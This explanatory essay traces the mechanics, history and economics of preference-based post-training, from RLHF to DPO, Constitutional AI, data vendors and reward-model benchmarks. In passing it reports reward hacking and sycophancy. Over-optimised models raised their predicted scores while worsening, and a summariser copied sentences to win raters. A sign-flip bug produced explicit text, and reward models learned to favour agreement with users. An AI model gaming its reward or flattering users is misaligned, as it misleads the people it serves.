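# Preference-based post-training of language models: how far money, cheap checking and commercial demand explain its progress

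## How preference-based training works and where it came from

Preference-based post-training takes a language model that has already been trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. The judgements come from hired raters, users, or other models used in place of people. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, developed it in the late 2010s, and it has since become a standard stage in building commercial assistants.

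In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips by having people compare 900 pairs of short clips of its movements, which took less than an hour. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used a method of the same design to train ChatGPT.

Preference-based training, a branch of alignment work, may have progressed so fast because developers spent heavily on it, or because teams could find out quickly and at little cost whether a change to training had raised the measured result. Commercial demand may lie behind both, since a company that sells an assistant has reason to pay for better answers and has users to judge them. Alignment may also have progressed less than it appears, because much of what improved was the product and only some of that improvement was alignment. Each explanation depends on a particular part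 of the training process, so judging any of them requires knowing how that process works.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may not answer a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments instead of a story. To address this, they trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that went through the full RLHF pipeline.

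The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. The resulting model is called the base policy or, in many papers, the reference model. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks outputs.

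The contractors then ranked answers to a larger set of some 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking makes efficient use of a rater's time, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. In an early version of the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked for scores from 1 to 10, but they gave this up because two careful raters would use the scale differently and because scores drifted as the model changed. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The top-ranked answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be preferred to the others shown.

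Raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the next step has to tolerate noise. Researchers usually handle this with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

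A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues note. To estimate the scores, the developer takes a language model, replaces its output layer with one that gives a single number, and trains it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. This is the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such models carry over to new raters by training them on four groups of contractors and testing them on a fifth. They predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data, which is not far below the rate at which the contractors agreed among themselves.

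The Bradley-Terry model bases its predictions only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. It also gives each answer a single score, so when raters are divided, by culture or politics for example, it can't represent the division and the score is a compromise. The score also reflects whatever raters tend to like, warranted or not, which turned out to include agreement with the user.

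The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the trained model itself produces, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Nobody labels anything at this stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran on 31,000 customer prompts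 with no human judgements attached, and this is where the economy of the method lies: a limited number of comparisons buys a scorer that can grade any number of answers.

Without the penalty, the reward model soon stops being useful. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out while training a model to write cheerful prose, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to the sort the reward model saw in training. The paper also measures what happens as the penalty weakens. Light optimisation against an early reward model improved summaries, according to raters. Further optimisation, which researchers call over-optimisation, made them worse while the predicted score kept rising,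 until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people preferred.

The KL penalty does not ensure that the score is a good one. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

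Preference training had lowered InstructGPT's results on several public benchmarks, and raising β did not fully restore them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added another term to the training objective, for ordinary next-word prediction on the pretraining text, which reversed most of the decline.

In practice, developers repeat this loop, because a reward model trained only on the old model's answers is unreliable on the new model's. For example, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training for the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

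### Doing without the reward model: DPO

RLHF is cumbersome because it involves training several large networks and sampling new answers from one of them throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the same objective has a closed-form solution, which makes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary.

Take a single prompt. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the objective above can go under one logarithm:

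$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers. It fails only in that it does not sum to one, which dividing by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, puts right. Call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

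The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal outcome of RLHF is the base policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. A score advantage of 0.2 multiplies one answer's odds against another by about 7.4 when β = 0.1 and by about 1.2 when β = 1.

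None of this was new in 2023. Ziegler and colleagues had written down the same formula four years earlier and used it to estimate how far their trained models fell short of the optimum. Nobody could train with it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

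The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, so when this expression goes into it, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the two models' probabilities and the comparison data alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

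Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $h$ is the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if the model is more likely to write that answer than the base policy was and negative if it is less likely. The loss is again an average over the comparisons.

Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the base policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. Later in training, suppose the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2 (the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the base policy was) and that of the rejected answer is −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474. Each pair's weight in the update is $\sigma$ of minus its margin, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly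 therefore count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-ratio falls further. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin and loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer.

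The DPO and RLHF objectives have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward written as a log-ratio can still represent every preference pattern that the Bradley-Terry model can. But DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while RLHF keeps scoring new answers from the model as it changes. In the original experiments on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, DPO did at least as well as PPO, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the result alone is weak evidence about much larger systems. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler implementation and steadier training.

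### Replacing the rater

The mathematics doesn't require a human to make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a language model make some of them. They wrote a list of roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers then have the model criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. They repeat this several times with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model is given a multiple-choice question asking which answer is better according to a principle. Its choices become the comparison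 data used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in the usual pipeline. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness, training their reward model on both. Human crowdworkers also judged the results, and they preferred the new assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the crowdworkers had been told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This may have favoured the new assistant, because its training method was partly intended to reduce evasion, whereas the older human labels had rewarded it.

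"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" proposes using a model to judge outputs, partly in the hope of supervising systems that people can no longer easily check, and partly for speed, since the objective can be changed without collecting new human labels. The paper concedes that this automates decisions further and may obscure them.

### The founding papers, 2017 to 2023

The Bradley-Terry model for learning from comparisons dates from 1952, and several groups had applied rankings to reinforcement learning by the early 2010s. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach at a larger scale. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and with 5,500 they made substantial progress on most of seven Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano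 and colleagues explicitly linked the work to alignment. Designers who write a simple reward for a complicated task often get a system that maximises the reward without doing what they intended, and the researchers connected this problem to the concerns about misaligned AI that Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had raised.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, later explained his reasons more fully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they took no interest in the deeper problem that people cannot always judge the consequences of what an AI does. He saw RLHF as a way to overcome the practical objection and get people working on that problem. He also says that early progress was slow. A prototype with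 language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and a version he had hoped to finish in the first half of 2018 took until 2019.

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied preference learning to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and used the KL penalty to keep its prose natural. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were checking for copying because it was a quick way to test accuracy. They presented the work as important for both capability and safety, noting that schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems would need to run in natural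 language.

A year later Stiennon and colleagues fixed much of this by working more closely with the raters. They collected comparisons in large batches (the dataset they released contains 64,832 comparisons), answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often raters agreed with the researchers. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. They said their methods were motivated "in part by longer-term concerns" about misalignment, and reasoned that the mistakes of stronger systems would be harder to spot than an invented fact in a summary.

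In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, with results that customers could notice. They worked on OpenAI's alignment team and called next-word prediction a misaligned objective, because predicting a web page differs from following an instruction. They also stated unusually plainly that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

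ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and people who were close to the work disagree about how much of its success RLHF explains. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic calls RLHF more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replies that RLHF had a real but modest advantage over supervised training, and that OpenAI's decision to build a conversational assistant and make it easy for anyone to try mattered more. Constitutional AI came out that December, and DPO came out the following May from a group based mainly at Stanford.

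Alignment plays a smaller part in the argument for DPO than it did in earlier work. Rafailov and colleagues mention safe and controllable systems in their introduction and refer throughout to aligning models with preferences, but they argue that their method is simpler and works equally well, which is a good engineering argument. In 2017 preferences were a means of conveying goals too complex to program, with more powerful systems in mind, but by 2023 fitting the preferences had become the task itself.

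### Preference training in 2026

Lambert describes post-training as a series of stages, each producing a new version of the model. Preference training typically starts from a version that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it works best on comparisons between answers from that model or a closely related one. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which are automatic tests of correctness such as comparison with a known answer. The two methods overlap, because a developer can also use such a test to create preference data by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. Developers still rely on preferences for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a test, such as clarity or tone.

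Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce comparison data for the most widely used models. Many products also show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Some companies train on those choices, while others use them only for evaluation. Smaller teams often use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. The balance between human and AI judgements for the latest models is not public, and as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

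## The case that money explains the progress

Comparison data from professional raters is expensive, and AI developers have spent heavily on it. This suggests that the progress came from large budgets, which bought more comparisons, better raters, more staff and more training runs, while other branches of alignment lacked such budgets and moved more slowly. No named author seems to hold exactly this view, but published work contains most of an argument for it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) come close in *Llama 2*, their account of Meta's openly released models, where they complain that the costs of computing and human annotation, together with companies' secrecy, hold back alignment research by everyone else.

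### What larger budgets bought

Money can explain the progress only if more spending produces better models. In preference training it does, because a developer can buy almost any number of comparisons, and more comparisons make a better reward model. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the data that Meta's raters produced each week. Accuracy rose with the amount of data and had not levelled off when they had used all of it. They considered reward-model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the quality of the finished chatbot, so on their account more spending would have improved the chatbot further.

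The expense also recurs, because the reward model has to be updated as the model it scores changes. Meta's team collected new comparisons each time they improved the chatbot, and trained five successive versions this way. A team that could afford only one round of data would have had to stop early or continue with a reward model that no longer suited the chatbot.

A larger budget can buy better judgements as well as more of them. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons for InstructGPT because of cost. They would have liked several labels on some examples to find out where raters disagreed. Meta's team found that the choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting model, and that a few thousand carefully written demonstrations gave better results than millions of third-party examples. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, after noticing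 that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and put more of the effort into comparisons.

Some vendors charge a great deal for quality. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that Surge AI charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. Surge relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion and found that about 30% of the original labels were badly wrong. For example, raters had marked sarcastic complaints about cold fast food as love. Surge had an obvious interest in that finding, but Google later spent more than $100 million a year with the company.

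Staff are harder to count. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors and the Llama 2 paper has 68, but many of the 68 worked on pretraining, so author counts are at best a rough indication of how many people worked on post-training.

### From 33,000 rankings to 1.4 million comparisons

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. For Llama 2, published a year later, Meta's raters made 1,418,091 comparisons. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each ranking yields several pairs, which gave InstructGPT between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Meta's raters wrote a prompt and chose between two answers,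 because the team wanted as many different prompts as possible. If each ranking and each comparison counts as one task, Meta's raters completed about 43 times as many tasks as OpenAI's.

Meta paid for comparisons that were relevant to its own model as much as for a large number of them, since many comparisons were already available for free. Touvron and colleagues list a public dataset of 1,038,480 comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, nearly as many as Meta paid for. They used public data of this kind to get started and kept it in the training mixture, but it could not train a reward model to judge Llama 2's own answers.

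The gain from all this data was modest by one measure. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with Meta's raters on 63% of held-out pairs. It reached 81% where the rater had called one answer significantly better, and 55%, barely above chance, where the rater saw almost no difference. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the chatbot. Still, if answers become harder to tell apart as models improve, each further comparison may help less, and a developer would have to keep spending more to improve its models at the same rate.

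Comparable totals for later leading models do not appear to be public. According to Contrary Research, Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, but its Llama 4 relied heavily on AI systems to create and label training data. Higher spending therefore does not necessarily mean more human comparisons.

There is also no public price for one comparison. Surge charges by the project and keeps its prices private, but its workers' pay gives some idea of the cost. In August 2026 its subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as law and medicine. If a generalist took five minutes over a comparison, the pay alone would be about $2 to $4. Half an hour of a specialist's time would cost about $38 to $75. These timings are invented for illustration, and the vendor's charge would be extra.

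### What the vendors earn

Most of the evidence about spending after 2023 comes from the revenues of human data vendors, which hire people to produce data for AI developers. Vinn and Hu (2025), reporting for Reuters, put Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and that of its rival Scale AI at $870 million. Contrary Research gives $1.2 billion for Surge, and Surge has published no newer figure. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report that Scale forecast revenue of $2 billion for 2025. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with it.

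Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment company, grew later and faster. It now finds doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train and test AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's financial documents, puts its revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue in November 2026, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the equivalent figure for Handshake, a student job site that moved into AI training in 2025, at nearly $1 billion, up from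 $550 million in January 2026.

Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what customers have paid. Mercor's annualised revenue for June 2026 was $2 billion, but doubling its revenue for the first half of the year gives about $1.2 billion.

Preference data accounts for an unknown share of these sums. Scale AI lists training data, RLHF, model evaluations and complete AI systems for businesses and governments among its products. Besides comparisons, Surge sells demonstrations, scoring guides, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and simulated environments where AI agents practise tasks. By August 2026 it was marketing the environments as its biggest product. The vendors do not appear to publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth since 2024 comes from preference data.

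The revenues also include the money that vendors pass on to their workers. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, a May post on Mercor's own site, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) put the payout at over $2 million a day, shared among more than 30,000 contractors. Gross revenue is still the right measure of what customers spend, but it can rise without any increase in the number of judgements. Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, so a developer who replaces generalists with experts pays more for each judgement.

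Vendor revenues, however, exclude what developers spend on raters they employ directly, computing for AI feedback, and the salaries of the researchers who design the training. The cost of preference training could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the vendors' accounts.

### Data against computing

Zhu and Kang asked whether human data now costs more than computing. They added up estimates of 2024 revenue for the major labelling companies, including Surge, Scale, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this with the total publicly reported computing costs of leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

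The computing costs cover only the final training run, leaving out the data centres and all the research before that run. They also count just one run for each of a handful of models, while the data total includes everything the vendors sold to any customer for any purpose. A broader measure of computing reverses the result. Contrary Research cites an estimate that AI companies spend only 10–20% as much on data as on computing. The estimate comes from the chief executive of Turing, another data vendor, who has little reason to understate the figure.

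Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that the labelling figure is largely due to Mercor and do not expect such growth to continue. The Information reported that Mercor's annualised revenue went from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months, but high growth rates are easier to reach from such a small base. Some of the rise may also fall outside the period, because Foody later said that Mercor reached $3 billion in 27 months, which puts the $1 million mark in 2024.

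The 88-fold figure is hard to believe as growth in total spending. Surge and Scale alone took in about $1.9 billion in 2024. An 88-fold rise would mean they took in little more than $20 million in 2023, when both already had large AI developers as customers. The figure may instead be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. Mercor could easily have dominated such an average, though it was too small to have much effect on the total.

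Zhu and Kang add two case studies, both of which assume a price of $100 a sample. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and was trained on about 140,000 samples. At the assumed price, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they compare $360 of computing with $60,000 for 600 annotations. They point out that data would still cost more than computing if their price were ten times too high. This holds only if people produced the samples, and they allow that MiniMax's could have come from another model. The $100 is also their guess at the price of a high-quality training problem, often one with a checkable answer, whereas choosing between two chatbot replies is a different and usually quicker job.

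The estimate makes it plausible that human data of all kinds had become a major cost of building leading models by 2024. But it includes no separate figure for preference data, so it supports the money argument only indirectly.

### The comparison with alignment grants

Public funding for alignment research is far smaller than vendor revenue. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, an international programme that the UK's AI Security Institute set up in 2025. Governments, charities and companies have together contributed £27 million (roughly $35 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Meta spent about four times that total with Surge in 2024, and Mercor's customers now spend about seven times that total each month.

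Philanthropists give much more than the UK-led programme. Their grants for AI safety came to roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, most of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and could more than double in 2026. Surge and Scale together earned about four times as much in 2024, and more than ten times the UK-led programme's funding. Both the grant and revenue figures are too high for this comparison, because AI safety grants also pay for policy work and training courses, and the vendors sell much besides preference data. The grant figures also leave out alignment research that AI companies pay for themselves.

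Less funding would explain slower progress in other alignment research only if researchers there could have used more money well. The Alignment Project offers some evidence that they could. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. But the number of applications doesn't establish how many deserved funding. More money might also have helped some kinds of alignment research much less than it helped preference training, where a developer can buy more comparisons.

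### Which came first

InstructGPT succeeded without an enormous budget. Reinforcement learning on the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues describe the combined cost of data and computing as a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Raters still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

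Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. A company that believed them had a reason to raise its budget. Vendors already had AI customers by then (OpenAI bought from Surge in 2021 and Anthropic did in 2022), but the billion-dollar revenues came after the method had worked. Contrary Research likewise describes Surge changing its products after each shift in AI research, first towards preference data and later towards training environments.

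If budgets grew because the results were already good, spending and progress would rise together even if the extra money achieved little. Meta's reward-model curves are evidence that it achieved something, because the method stayed the same while the amount of data grew. However, the curves cover a single project and measure how well a model predicts raters' choices. Early results may well have attracted money that then paid for further improvement. Spending totals cannot separate these two effects. Separating them would require cases in which budgets and results did not rise together, such as small teams that did well with very little money.

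## The case that cheap checking explains the progress

A large budget lets a team try many changes to a model, but the team still has to find out which ones worked. In preference training, it can usually do this quickly. A researcher can change the data mixture, the coefficient β or the training method, train a small model, and learn within hours whether raters, or a model used in their place, prefer its answers to the old ones. Researchers can catch mistakes before anyone builds on them and compare rival methods such as PPO and DPO on the same prompts. A team that gets a result every working day can test about 250 changes a year, compared with 12 if each result takes a month. On this view, preference training advanced faster than other alignment research because its researchers got results quickly, whereas nobody in the other areas could tell which changes were improvements.

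### Leike and Wei on why checking matters

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, gave an early version of this explanation while working at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he writes that researchers can iterate once they have a basic system that works at least barely and a proxy metric that shows whether a change has improved it. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the metric was human preference, which developers could use to tune training settings, change the data mixture, and compare supervised fine-tuning with PPO. He writes that conceptual alignment research has no such metric. The best sign of progress there, in his view, is whether other researchers believe in the work, and they largely disagree.

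Leike also argues that evaluating is usually easier than generating. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He made this argument to defend a plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people check it, but RLHF relies on the same asymmetry.

His figures for academic research support his case less than he suggests. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But committees reject most papers, so they would often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time.

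The AI researcher Jason Wei made a broader claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
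- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by degree and not only pass or fail them.

Wei argues that when a task has these properties, a network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. He points out that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) have been easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. This record is partly due to selection because, as he says, a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular.

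Human preferences only partly fit the law. Raters often disagree, so there is no agreed truth and the signal is noisy, and each comparison may take a person minutes. A reward model is faster, can judge far more responses, and gives a continuous score. Wei notes that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program. Collecting comparisons to train a reward model is work of this kind, though the raters' disagreements carry over into the model.

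### The checking tools, from cheapest to slowest

The cheapest check needs no new human judgements. Researchers hold back some comparisons from the training data and count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that accuracy on older public datasets could not rise much above 60–70% because raters disagreed. They therefore assembled 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a working program paired with a buggy version of it. A reward model scores a point when it rates the better answer higher, so guessing earns 50%. The overall score averages accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and includes the older datasets at half weight. Testing one model took about 12 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

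*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder and much faster to run. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A run takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. On a single processor rented at $3 an hour (both illustrative assumptions), the 8-minute run would cost about 40 cents.

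Testing a reward model takes 8 minutes, so researchers can try many training recipes. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different starting models, datasets and settings, and testing them all would take 16 hours. Developers had usually trained reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid the kind of overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw with InstructGPT. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of the 18 strongest models they singled out had been trained for two passes.

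The same paper contains good evidence against relying on benchmark scores, the cheapest check. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. But they were a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Nine reward models that suited it, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, all raised that average to around 60. Three with higher benchmark scores, between 69 and 73, left it between 54.5 and 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to having built the three from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B from the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found a similar weakness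 in *RewardBench*, where higher scores among the best reward models went with worse results after RLHF.

Agreement with human preferences is harder to determine from these benchmarks because most of their labels record which answer is correct, not which one people liked. Across the 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.89 with scores on a test built from public votes. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses both benchmarks to compare ways of judging answers.

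Reward-model accuracy does not directly measure the quality of the finished assistant, so researchers often use another language model to judge the assistant's answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that conventional benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests of knowledge, could barely distinguish chat models from the base models underneath them. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing and mathematics. The judge can score each answer or compare two models' answers directly. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because ten models make 45 pairs, but it can miss small differences. For comparisons, Zheng and colleagues ran the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both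 times.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, based on some 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. Model judges also have biases, including a preference for longer answers. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the standard instructions, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution, which is the kind of advance work that Wei describes.

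AlpacaEval, another automatic test from 2023, uses a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and reports the win rate. Running either test takes only a few hundred or a few thousand calls to the judge. At an assumed one cent per call, grading all 160 MT-Bench answers once would cost $1.60. The chat sections of *RewardBench* reuse questions and answers from both tests. Model judges remain common in 2026.

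Public voting again relies on people to judge answers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The site turns the votes into ratings using Elo, the chess rating system, or the Bradley-Terry model, here with a score for each language model rather than each answer. On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

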